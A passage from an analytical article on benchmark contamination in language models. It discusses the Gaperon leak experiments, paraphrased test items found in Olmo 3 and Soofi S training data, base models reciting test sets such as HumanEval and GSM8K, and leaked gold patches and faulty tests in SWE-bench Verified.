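|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.0 | 64.9 | +12.8 | 52.2 | 79.8 | +27.5 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 70.4 | 80.2 | +9.8 | 69.6 | 84.8 | +15.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.9 | 59.2 | +4.4 | 55.9 | 70.9 | +15.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 82.1 | 83.8 | +1.7 | 83.5 | 89.9 | +6.4 |
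| HellaSwag | 72.7 | 74.5 | +1.9 | 75.6 | 88.3 | +12.8 |
| BoolQ | 76.2 | 81.6 | +5.3 | – | – | – |
| Commonsense QA | – | – | – | 64.7 | 80.3 | +15.6 |
| French Belebele | 73.9 | 77.4 | +3.6 | 74.1 | 84.1 | +10.0 |
| French ARC-Challenge | 51.1 | 53.0 | +2.0 | 51.5 | 65.7 | +14.2 |
| French HellaSwag | 65.9 | 69.2 | +3.3 | 65.7 | 86.3 | +20.6 |
| French BoolQ | 71.9 | 56.7 | −15.2 | – | – | – |
| Average | 67.1 | 70.1 | +3.0 | 65.9 | 81.1 | +15.3 |

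The 8B model gained an average of 4.9 points and the 24B model gained 15.2 on the eight benchmarks used to test both. The 1.5B model gained only 0.4 points on a slightly different set of seven.

The runs differed in more than model size, so the apparent strong effect of size may partly have other causes. The 24B model had trained on half as many tokens as the 8B model. Its learning rate fell to zero in Pepper's last phase, while the 8B model's stayed constant. If the Garlic runs followed the same schedules, the falling rate may have helped the larger model retain the repeated items.

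The leak changed how the models compare with others. On MMLU, the 8B model went from 13 points behind Llama 3.1 8B to level with it. The 24B model went from 26 points behind Gemma 3 27B to slightly ahead, although Gemma still had the higher average.

### The fall on French BoolQ

On BoolQ, the yes-or-no test, the 8B model improved in English but lost 15 points in French, and *Gaperon* gives no reason. The French scores are consistent with a test of 178 questions, of which Pepper would have answered 128 correctly and Garlic 101. With so few questions, two models' scores can differ by about 10 points by chance, so chance could explain part of the fall but probably not all of it.

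Other models' results on this test are also erratic. Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.6% in English and 61.8% in French, and OLMo 2 7B scored 84.9% and 50.6%. Mistral 7B did better in French than in English. A model that tends to answer "yes", or tends to answer "no", whatever the passage says, would produce differences like these. The last phase may have given Garlic such a tendency. Counting how often each version answers "yes" would be an easy check.

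Without French BoolQ, the 8B model's average gain rises from 3.0 to 5.0 points.

### Hundreds of passes and still far from 100%

The researchers also trained 8B versions with different shares of the leaked collection in the last phase, up to 75%, and tested them without examples in the prompt. Matching Qwen2-7B's average score required a share of 16%. In this setting, Pepper averaged 57.0%, Qwen2-7B 64.7% and the released Garlic model 65.2%. If these averages cover the same benchmarks as the comparison of shares, raising the share to 16% added nearly 8 points, and tripling it from there added about half a point more.

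A share of 16% is 16 billion tokens of benchmark data, more than any web crawl would include by accident. At the higher shares, the model trained on the whole collection several hundred times. If a share of 50% meant 300 passes, for instance, 16% would mean about 100.

An MMLU score of 64.9% is surprisingly low after so much repetition, since Chai and colleagues' Mistral model needed only five copies to get nearly all of its leaked MMLU questions right. The Gaperon researchers suggest that the rest of the data mix acts as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the leaked items too closely. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bordt and colleagues' models learned their most-repeated questions almost completely even though nearly all of their training data was web text. The Gaperon researchers also contrast their result with the complete memorisation that early leaks seem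 to allow, but early leaks had the smallest effect in most of the experiments on timing.

A mismatch between the memorized text and the test is a more likely cause. Shuffling the options requires the model to remember the text of the right answer and then find its letter. The leaked questions may also have been laid out differently from the test prompt. Hidayat and colleagues blamed a similar mismatch for their models' wrong answers to leaked questions.

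The results above 75% fit this explanation. Scores became extremely sensitive to prompt wording and collapsed when the test format differed even slightly from the training format. The models had apparently memorised the items as strings of text, much as the small models in the MATH experiment had. Since Inria has released the models and the leaked collection, anyone could check whether Garlic scores near 100% when the prompt copies the training layout exactly.

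### CareQA and three tests that hardly moved

To measure transfer, the researchers tested the 8B models on four benchmarks that they had left out of the leaked collection. CareQA consists of multiple-choice questions from Spanish healthcare exams. PROST tests reasoning about physical objects, StoryCloze asks for the right ending to a short story, and ANLI asks whether a statement follows from a passage. The accuracy in percent was:

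| Test | Pepper | Garlic, 8% share | Garlic, 16% share | Garlic, 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CareQA | 39.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| PROST | 32.8 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| StoryCloze | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| ANLI (first round) | 40.5 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 |

CareQA scores rose by up to 16.9 points, almost as much as MMLU scores without examples in the prompt, which rose 18.8 points (from 43.4% to 62.1%). PROST scores rose slightly as the leaked share grew, and scores on the other two tests barely changed. The released model's over-estimation on MMLU is about 3 points if CareQA is the comparison benchmark and about 18 if StoryCloze is.

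Garlic may have improved on CareQA because the leaked collection taught it some medicine. MMLU alone includes questions on anatomy, medical genetics and professional medicine. The model may instead have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general, without learning any medicine.

The pattern of scores on the leaked tests supports the second explanation. The researchers used the Evaluation Harness, software that in its usual settings has a model answer MMLU, Commonsense QA, Belebele and CareQA by choosing a letter. On tests such as ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA, StoryCloze and PROST, it compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, so the model never has to connect an answer with its letter. Without examples in the prompt, Garlic gained 18.8 points on MMLU, 30.1 on Commonsense QA and 21.8 on French Belebele, but at most 7.2 on the six English tests scored by comparing full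 answers.

Solved examples in the prompt show a model the format, so their effect roughly indicates how much practice with the format raises scores. Five examples raised Pepper's MMLU score by 8.7 points and Garlic's by only 2.7, presumably because Garlic had already learned the format. Garlic's 18.8-point lead on MMLU therefore shrinks by about 6 points when both models get examples. If the effect is similar on CareQA, familiarity with the format accounts for a substantial part of the gain there, but not all of it.

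The researchers also fine-tuned the 8B Pepper model on the Tulu 3 instruction data, and its MMLU score with five examples was 52.6%, barely above the original 52.0%. General practice in answering questions therefore added almost nothing once the prompt contained examples. The rest of the CareQA gain may come from something more specific, such as medical content or extensive practice with exam questions.

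Even an 8% share meant many passes over the same questions, enough to learn either their format or the medical facts in them, so the plateau at that share does not show which the model learned.

A smaller experiment on medical questions gives mixed evidence. *Medical Data Anneal*, from Marin, a project that trains language models in public, describes a late training phase in which the model saw about 500 million tokens of medical questions and answers four times. Its average on six medical and biological subjects in MMLU rose from 59.9% to 72.1%. The team then found that one of its sources shared many ten-word sequences with MMLU. Training without the overlapping material gave an average of 60.3%, which removed nearly all of the gain.

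That seems to count against both explanations, since the cleaned data still included medical content and practice with the format. But the average includes a sharp, unexplained drop in biology, and Marin reports that the other subjects still did very well. The base model had probably also learned the question format from earlier question-and-answer data. In the original run, the model got better at predicting unseen questions from the same medical datasets but not much better at predicting medical research papers, which favours the format explanation over the knowledge one.

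Researchers could separate the two explanations for the CareQA gain by training another branch from the checkpoint where Pepper and Garlic split. This branch would use the Garlic mix, with each medical or biological question replaced by one on another subject in the same format. If it still gained about 15 points on CareQA, practice with the format would be enough to explain the gain. If the gain disappeared, the medical questions would explain it. A simpler first step, which needs no further training, would be to test Pepper and Garlic on CareQA with five examples in the prompt.

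Neither comparison would show whether the test sets themselves mattered, because training sets could give a model the same practice. Finding out would require a branch in which the training sets had a 50% share and there were no test items, like the in-domain control that Palavalli and colleagues used. The Gaperon researchers suspect that a much larger share of instruction and mathematics data might also have improved Pepper, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

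### Stories from a contaminated model

Multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of how well a model writes, so the researchers had the 8B models continue the openings of several hundred short children's stories from the TinyStories collection. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded each continuation from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style.

As the leaked share rose from zero to 50%, scores for coherence, originality and style each fell by roughly half a point, while grammar stayed about the same. Half a point is an eighth of the scale, so a reader might notice the difference, but the model could still write a story.

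This comparison used Young as the baseline rather than Pepper. Another 400 billion tokens of training separate Garlic from Young, including benchmark training sets and more instruction-like data, and these may account for some of the decline. Comparing Garlic with Pepper, or the Garlic versions with one another, would better isolate the effect of the leak. Even then, the cause might be the kind of text rather than its source in test sets. When half of the last 100 billion tokens are exam questions, a model trains much less on continuing stories, and exam questions from outside the test sets might do the same harm.

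Benchmark scores would not have revealed the decline. Even before the leak, they were a poor guide to writing quality. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the 8B Pepper model's continuations of recent scientific abstracts to those of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, although both scored more than 10 points higher than Pepper on MMLU.

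## Reworded test questions in Olmo 3 and Soofi S

Developers usually remove test questions from training data with an n-gram filter, which deletes any text that shares a run of n consecutive words or tokens with a test question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Ari Spiesberger and colleagues list the methods described in nine model releases. DeepSeek-R1's developers looked for shared runs of 10, GPT-3's for runs of 13 and Claude Opus 4.5's for runs of 20, while GPT-4's looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions comparing texts by meaning, and it gives no details.

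Suppose a test contains this invented question:

> A farmer sells 12 crates of apples at 9 dollars each and spends 30 dollars on fuel. How much money does the farmer have left?

A training set might contain this version:

> After paying 30 dollars for petrol, how much remains of what a grower earned from selling a dozen apple crates for 9 dollars apiece?

Both versions have the same calculation and the same answer, 78 dollars. But they never share more than two words in a row, so a 13-gram filter keeps the second one. A 2-gram filter would catch it, but would also delete a large part of the web, because phrases like "how much" are so common.

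Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues drew attention to this weakness in 2023 with *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes, reports that a 13-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% on MMLU after training on reworded test questions. Paraphrases and translations passed both n-gram filters and filters based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The embedding filters could not reliably tell a reworded question about US history from a different one.

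Yang, Chiang and colleagues deliberately added their reworded questions to training data, but Spiesberger and colleagues looked for similar material that had got into Olmo 3's published training data by accident.

### Searching the Olmo 3 data by meaning

The search covered a random 1% of the pre-training and mid-training text and all the data used to turn the base model into Olmo 3 Instruct. It used four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (468 competitive programming problems), MuSR (250 murder mysteries in which the model must name the killer) and ZebraLogic (1,000 logic-grid puzzles).

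Spiesberger and colleagues computed an embedding for every text and ranked the training texts by their similarity to each test item. For the two programming benchmarks, they took the 100 closest texts from each of five datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each one duplicated the test item. The larger Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs Flash flagged.

A training item counts as a duplicate here if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This covers much more than rewording. For example, one MBPP task is to check whether two lists have an element in common, and a text that asks for a list of all the common elements counts as its duplicate. Only 10% of the CodeForces duplicates and 19% of the MBPP ones were paraphrases in the same language. The largest group, at 63% and 43% respectively, was different problems that the same algorithm solves.

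By this definition, every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate. The MBPP result is probably due more to how basic the tasks are than to leaks. Any large collection of code will contain many examples of tasks like computing the volume of a sphere or sorting a dictionary by value. A programming tutorial that covers the volume of a sphere isn't a leaked test question in the usual sense, even if training on it makes the test easier.

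The CodeForces figure of 75.9% is less certain. The judge examined up to 500 texts for each problem and confirmed only two or three duplicates per problem on average. Wrongly accepting just 0.2% of the texts would have given each problem an average of one false duplicate. The researchers checked the judge against some hand-labelled pairs, but 23 CodeForces pairs per category are too few to rule out such a low error rate. They regard 75.9% as a lower bound, because the judge also missed real duplicates and the search covered little of the pre-training data. It is unclear whether the missed duplicates affect the figure more than the false ones.

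Filters would have removed few of the duplicates. Olmo 3's own method caught 5.8% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. Five methods combined caught only 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs, and those five plus two designed for code caught only 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures somewhat understate how well filters work, because the Olmo team had filtered its data before the search and may have removed the easier cases.

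The reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles, including 70% or more of those with grids of four by four or larger. An n-gram filter should catch exact copies if the benchmark is on its list, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error. Olmo 3 Instruct's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies were the likely cause. But the score had risen by 10 points in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies of the puzzles, so ordinary improvement could explain some or all of the later rise.

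They found no duplicates of MuSR at all.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers made their own. For MuSR, they kept the logic of each mystery and generated a new story around it. Some versions also changed clues that did not affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, reordered the clues or swapped one category for another, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and generated alternative programs.

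They then fine-tuned the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model on duplicates of half of each benchmark, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original wording of both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark: TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The accuracy in percent was:

| Benchmark | Duplicates | Before | After, leaked half | After, unleaked half | Related benchmark, before | Related benchmark, after |
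|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | new story, several clues changed | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

MuSR scores rose by up to 22 points, and by about the same amount on both halves, so whether a particular mystery had leaked made no visible difference.

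The model probably learned a method from the worked answers. Claude Opus 4.5 itself scores 91.6% on MuSR, not far above the fine-tuned model. With worked answers by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, the fine-tuned model reached only about 82%. Fine-tuning also improved results on unleaked mysteries, which simply memorising who the killer was would not explain.

If so, murder mysteries from outside the benchmark might have worked just as well. Spiesberger and colleagues trained on the texts in the Olmo 3 data that were most similar to MuSR without being duplicates, and saw almost no change. But that data contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery. A better control would be new mysteries from the program that generated the benchmark.

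The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because the model had already trained on about half of the puzzles during reinforcement learning. Exact copies still raised accuracy, but reworded ones had little effect, and combining all three kinds of change lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their solutions too different from those in the test.

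Exact copies raised MBPP scores almost exclusively on the leaked half, while reworded copies raised them on both halves and added nearly 12 points on HumanEval. The HumanEval gain is only slightly larger than chance could produce on a test of 164 problems. If the gain is real, the reworded copies may simply have been good training material. The prompt used to generate the alternative programs specified a different approach each time and a comment above every line.

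### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

In those experiments the model trained on little except duplicates, so the researchers also tried a lower proportion, based on the Olmo 3 data. In that data, about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a given MBPP problem were duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 examples.

They built a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A second set had four exact copies of each, and a third had none. They fine-tuned three base models on each set. After ten passes, the contaminated models outscored their clean twins by this many points:

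| Model | Reworded, leaked half | Reworded, unleaked half | Exact, leaked half | Exact, unleaked half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 | +23.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 | +38.8 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 | +37.7 | +11.7 |

When trained on exact copies, both Qwen models answered at least 99% of the leaked mysteries correctly, and most of the gain came from recall. Reworded copies raised scores less on the leaked half, but about as much or more on the unleaked half. The gap between the two halves was therefore only 3 to 6 points, which makes a reworded leak harder to detect by comparing them.

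The dose is only partly realistic. It comes from MBPP, whose basic tasks have many equivalents, while CodeForces problems had only a few duplicates each and MuSR had none. All 125 mysteries also leaked together, so they made up 5% of the training set, and over ten passes the model trained on some version of each mystery 40 times.

After five passes, reworded duplicates had raised scores on the unleaked half of the test by 12.6 points in Qwen3.5 and 5.2 in Qwen3. Olmo 3 gained a lead over its clean counterpart only later, partly because the counterpart's score on that half fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

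### Inflation or narrow learning

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The size of the over-estimation depends on the comparison test. After training on exact copies of half of MuSR, scores rose by 21.9 points on the leaked half and 21.3 points on the unleaked half, but fell by 0.6 points on TrueDetective. Over-estimation is therefore less than 1 point compared with the unleaked half and 22.5 points compared with TrueDetective.

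One argument for the larger figure is that few people care how well a model solves murder mysteries from one particular generator. They read a MuSR score as evidence of multi-step reasoning, so a gain limited to MuSR makes the score misleading.

On the other hand, the model did get better at solving mysteries it had not seen. If this improvement counts as inflation, so does most of what a model learns from a benchmark's official training set, which is not usually considered a leak.

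"Narrow learning" seems the better name for what happened to the model. The score still overstates the model's general reasoning, though not its ability to solve mysteries of this kind. Reporting both comparisons, with unseen items and with a related benchmark, avoids having to choose one meaning for the score.

It is also uncertain how narrow the learning was. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show a modest improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Of the three benchmarks, only HumanEval tests the same skill at a suitable difficulty, and its score rose after training on reworded duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the flat scores are only weak evidence against transfer. They recommend that developers report a related benchmark on which the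 model scores well above chance.

### GPQA questions in Soofi S

In Soofi S, the reworded questions came from the developers' own data pipeline. Soofi S is a German-English model with 31.6 billion parameters, built by a consortium of German research institutes and companies. The Soofi project presented the model in July 2026 but was still testing it with industrial partners and had not released it for general use. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the training, and a revised version also describes the leak.

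One of the training sets, QA-base, was meant to contain paraphrased questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Soon after its publication, outsiders noticed that it also contained paraphrased GPQA test questions, including some from GPQA Diamond, along with machine translations into German. The developers confirmed this.

The mistake happened because the pipeline selected data labelled "train". GPQA has no training set, but its only set of questions has that label by default on Hugging Face, where most developers get such data. The same mistake let in test items from TruthfulQA, BLiMP (a grammar test) and the Inverse Scaling tasks, which look for things that larger models do worse.

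The leak occurred in pre-training, although the report counts the English part of QA-base as "SFT" data. The developers used QA-base in the annealing phase, which covered about 6.6 trillion of the model's roughly 27 trillion training tokens. QA-base made up about 0.05% of this phase's data, or 3.3 billion tokens, and only part of that was test questions. But the developers shuffled the data evenly through the phase, so leaked questions could appear until the end of it, and the effect of those late questions had little time to fade.

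During annealing, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers had been tracking it and saw nothing suspicious, because scores on other benchmarks were rising too, by 9.0 points on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects and 18.3 points on HumanEval. Droste and colleagues conclude that a diluted, paraphrased leak inflates scores slowly, in a way that looks just like real improvement.

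The curve could look the same even if the leak had no effect, because annealing also brought better data and a falling learning rate, which both tend to raise scores on everything. Measuring the inflation would require training a second model from the end of the main pre-training phase on the same mixture without the test questions. This would repeat about a quarter of the training, though a shorter run on a smaller model could give a rough estimate.

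The revised report drops GPQA Diamond and its German version from all results and recalculates every model's averages without GPQA. It also withdraws a group of held-out benchmarks that had included GPQA. On the new averages, Soofi S leads Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 0.6 points in English and 4.6 in German.

These averages may still reflect the legitimate part of QA-base. More than half of it was German, so Soofi S had trained on German versions of benchmark questions. That could account for some of the German lead, although Soofi S also trained on far more German text than Nemotron did. On code, Soofi S is slightly ahead of Nemotron on HumanEval (73.8% against 72.2%) but behind on LBPP, a newer test designed to avoid leaks (31.0% against 38.1%). Both tests are small enough that chance could explain these differences.

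The project has also released a version of QA-base without the items from the four affected benchmarks. The corrections don't change the model itself, so Droste and colleagues warn against treating its scores on those benchmarks as a sign of ability.

For future training runs, the developers will check each benchmark's original publication to see which of its data is meant for training. That check would have prevented this leak. They will also screen the final mixture for n-gram overlap with their tests, but this screening might well have missed the leak because the leaked questions were paraphrases and translations.

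## Leaks found in released base models and coding agents

The leaks in Olmo 3 and Soofi S were found because the developers had published their training data. Most developers keep theirs private, so outsiders have to look for leaked items in what the models write. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, does this for four base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base.

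A base model continues whatever text it gets. In a typical test, the prompt contains a few solved examples and a new question, and the software cuts the model off once it has answered. The researchers removed the cut-off and let each model write to a fixed length. A benchmark item counted as leaked if it was not in the prompt and the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. For code, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own reference program, not just write a different one that passed the tests.

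After answering a test question, ERNIE often wrote out the ones that came next in the test set. After solving HumanEval problem 66, it wrote out problems 67 to 70 with their reference programs, including the misspelling "examble" from the original problem 67. After answering one question from OpenBookQA (elementary science), it wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched the test set exactly. On GSM8K, it produced the worked solutions along with the questions.

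A model could hardly write test items in their original order unless it had trained on text that listed them in that order. The likely source is therefore a copy of the test file rather than web pages that quote single questions. The outputs don't show whether the leak happened in the main pre-training run or in mid-training, or how many copies there were. The small models in the MATH experiment needed about 100 copies, but larger models need fewer.

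The percentage of each test set that the models reproduced was:

| Benchmark | Items | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 448 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MBPP | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
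| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

The WinoGrande matches are a false alarm. The benchmark's sentences come in pairs, and a model that sees one can write the other without having trained on it. The researchers therefore do not treat the matches as evidence of a leak, and the nearly equal percentages support their view.

The method is more likely to miss leaks on the other benchmarks. It does not detect paraphrases, so it would not have caught most of the leaked questions in Soofi S. The output limit was also only 256 tokens on MMLU and MBPP, enough for perhaps one or two further questions, compared with 4,096 on GPQA-Main.

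The zeros for MATH-500 therefore don't show that the training data was clean. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia searched its own training data and found matches for a quarter of the MATH-500 problems and about 15% of two other benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had the most matched questions, 1,254. Nvidia counted much more than word-for-word copies. It told the language model that judged the pairs to also count a training problem if solving it would give the answer to the test question. Searching the training data and checking the model's output can give very different counts for the same benchmark.

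### Marking every detected item wrong

To estimate how much the scores depended on leaked items, the researchers marked every detected item wrong and recomputed the scores, calling the result the Anti-Hack score. The average over 20 benchmarks falls from 78.0 to 76.5 for DeepSeek, from 79.9 to 78.6 for Hy3, from 80.0 to 75.0 for MiMo, and from 85.2 to 68.6 for ERNIE, which drops from first place to last.

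This drop overstates the inflation unless the same model, trained without the leaked questions, would get every detected question wrong. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.21% to 17.21%, but a clean version of a current model would be unlikely to fail four fifths of these grade-school arithmetic problems. The other three models, with at most 5% of the questions detected, scored between 72% and 85%.

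The published figures are detailed enough to work out how ERNIE did on the detected items and on the rest:

| Benchmark | Original score | Adjusted score | Correct among detected items | Correct among the rest | Original scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% | 88.4 to 95.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% | 71.7 to 85.3 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76% | 50% | 47.5 to 50.9 |
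| MBPP | 92.6 | 83.6 | 98% | 92% | 72.2 to 77.4 |

On GSM8K, ERNIE solved 92% of the detected questions and 86% of the others. It may have done well on the others because it is good at grade-school arithmetic. The same model trained without the leaked questions would then score about 86%, and the inflation would be about 5 points, not 74. Alternatively, most of the others may also have leaked but gone undetected because ERNIE didn't write them out. The 86% would then be inflated too, and the true inflation would be larger than 5 points by an unknown amount. The adjusted score is 17.21% in either case.

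The evidence of a gain is clearer on GPQA-Main. ERNIE got 76% of the detected questions right and 50% of the rest, close to what the other models scored on the whole test. If the same model trained without the leak would also have scored about 50%, the leak raised ERNIE's score by about 9 points, roughly a third of the 26 points the adjustment subtracts.

Even this comparison is biased, because a question counts as detected only if the model wrote the correct answer after it, which skews the detected set towards questions the model can answer anyway. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also gives results for a looser rule that requires only the question text. By that rule, ERNIE reproduced 44.6% of GPQA-Main and got 68% of those questions right, compared with 52% of the rest. The gap shrinks from 26 points to 16, and the estimated inflation from 9 points to 7. On GSM8K, the corresponding accuracies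 are 92% and 88%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment can also remove too little. ERNIE's adjusted score on MBPP, 83.6%, is still 6 points higher than the best unadjusted score among the other three models. ERNIE may be better at basic Python, or it may have trained on many more MBPP tasks than could be detected with the short output limit.

The two versions of HumanEval show how much the adjusted score depends on the exact text of the reference program. HumanEval+ has the same problems with more thorough tests, and some of its reference programs differ. ERNIE reproduced about 98% of the problem descriptions in both. It usually continued with the original HumanEval program, so it matched the reference program for 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+. As a result, its adjusted score is 3.66% on HumanEval and 78.66% on HumanEval+, although a model that has memorised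 a correct program can use it on either benchmark.

Four benchmarks (HumanEval, OpenBookQA, GSM8K and GPQA-Main) account for 14 of the 16.6 points that ERNIE's average loses when the detected items are marked wrong. Leaving those items out of the four benchmarks instead would lower the average by less than one point. That estimate is probably too low, because some of the remaining items may have leaked undetected. It also uses only six HumanEval problems. For DeepSeek, a third of the 1.5-point loss comes from WinoGrande, where the matches aren't evidence of a leak.

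The change in ranking also comes largely from the adjustment. On seven of the 20 benchmarks, the researchers detected at most 0.5% of the items in any of the four models. The original scores on those seven average 83.9% for ERNIE, 82.0% for Hy3, 80.1% for MiMo and 77.6% for DeepSeek. ERNIE is still first, but it leads Hy3 by 1.9 points, compared with 5.3 points on all 20 benchmarks, so the leak may account for about 3 points of its lead. This estimate is rough because the seven benchmarks test a different mix of skills and a low detection rate doesn't rule out a leak.

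The adjusted score is more useful as a warning. If a model can recite 96% of HumanEval, its score of 100% is not evidence that it can write new programs of that kind. It may still be able to, but testing that requires new problems.

### Remembered fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Similar problems affect benchmarks for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands to complete a task. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the description of a reported problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Tests hidden from the agent then check the result. The label is the fix a human programmer originally wrote, known as the gold patch.

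In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites leaked solutions and faulty tests as the reasons.

The solutions can leak even if a developer filters out every copy of the benchmark, because the projects are public, popular sources of training data and their later versions contain the fixes.

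To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 knew the task description, the gold patch and the tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details. One language model judged how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. People then reviewed the published examples. All three models could reproduce material from at least some tasks:

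- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a sentence about a login function in the web framework Django. It named the right file and function and wrote the condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in a change to the astronomy package Astropy, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It gave details of the problem description and the corrected pattern for valid usernames in Django, along with the line numbers of the change.

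Gemini's answer is better evidence of a leaked label than Claude Opus 4.5's, because it included line numbers that belong to the patch and do not appear in the finished code. Claude quoted lines that the fix deleted, so they were in the code that any agent receives at the start of the task. Quoting them shows that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, which gives it little unfair advantage. GPT-5 had also told Claude that the change was meant to stop an automatic conversion, which is what the deleted lines did.

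OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's response as the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition in the wrong place. The human programmer's fix checks it after looking for the username under an alternative field name. GPT-5.2's version checks it before that step, so the function would reject some valid logins. The model had clearly memorised part of the fix, but an agent that relied on this memory alone might still have failed the task.

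A leak helps a model most when the task description leaves out something that the tests require. One Django task needs a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. If memory explained all 31 solutions, it would have added 6.2 points to the model's score, but some may have been good guesses, and OpenAI does not give its own estimate.

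### Tests that reject correct code

The second reason, faulty tasks, would matter even if nothing had leaked. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to improve the diagrams from the code checker Pylint, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem but chooses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three that the original programmer fixed together. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

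The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible without inside knowledge of the tests, a clean model could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the leading models were already close to that limit. Further gains would increasingly have to come from tasks that a model can pass only by guessing or remembering what the tests check.

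Faulty tests therefore increase the advantage that a leak gives. They lower every model's score, but a model that has memorised the missing requirements loses fewer points than a clean one. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same search found fewer and milder signs of leaks and no model could produce a complete gold patch.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

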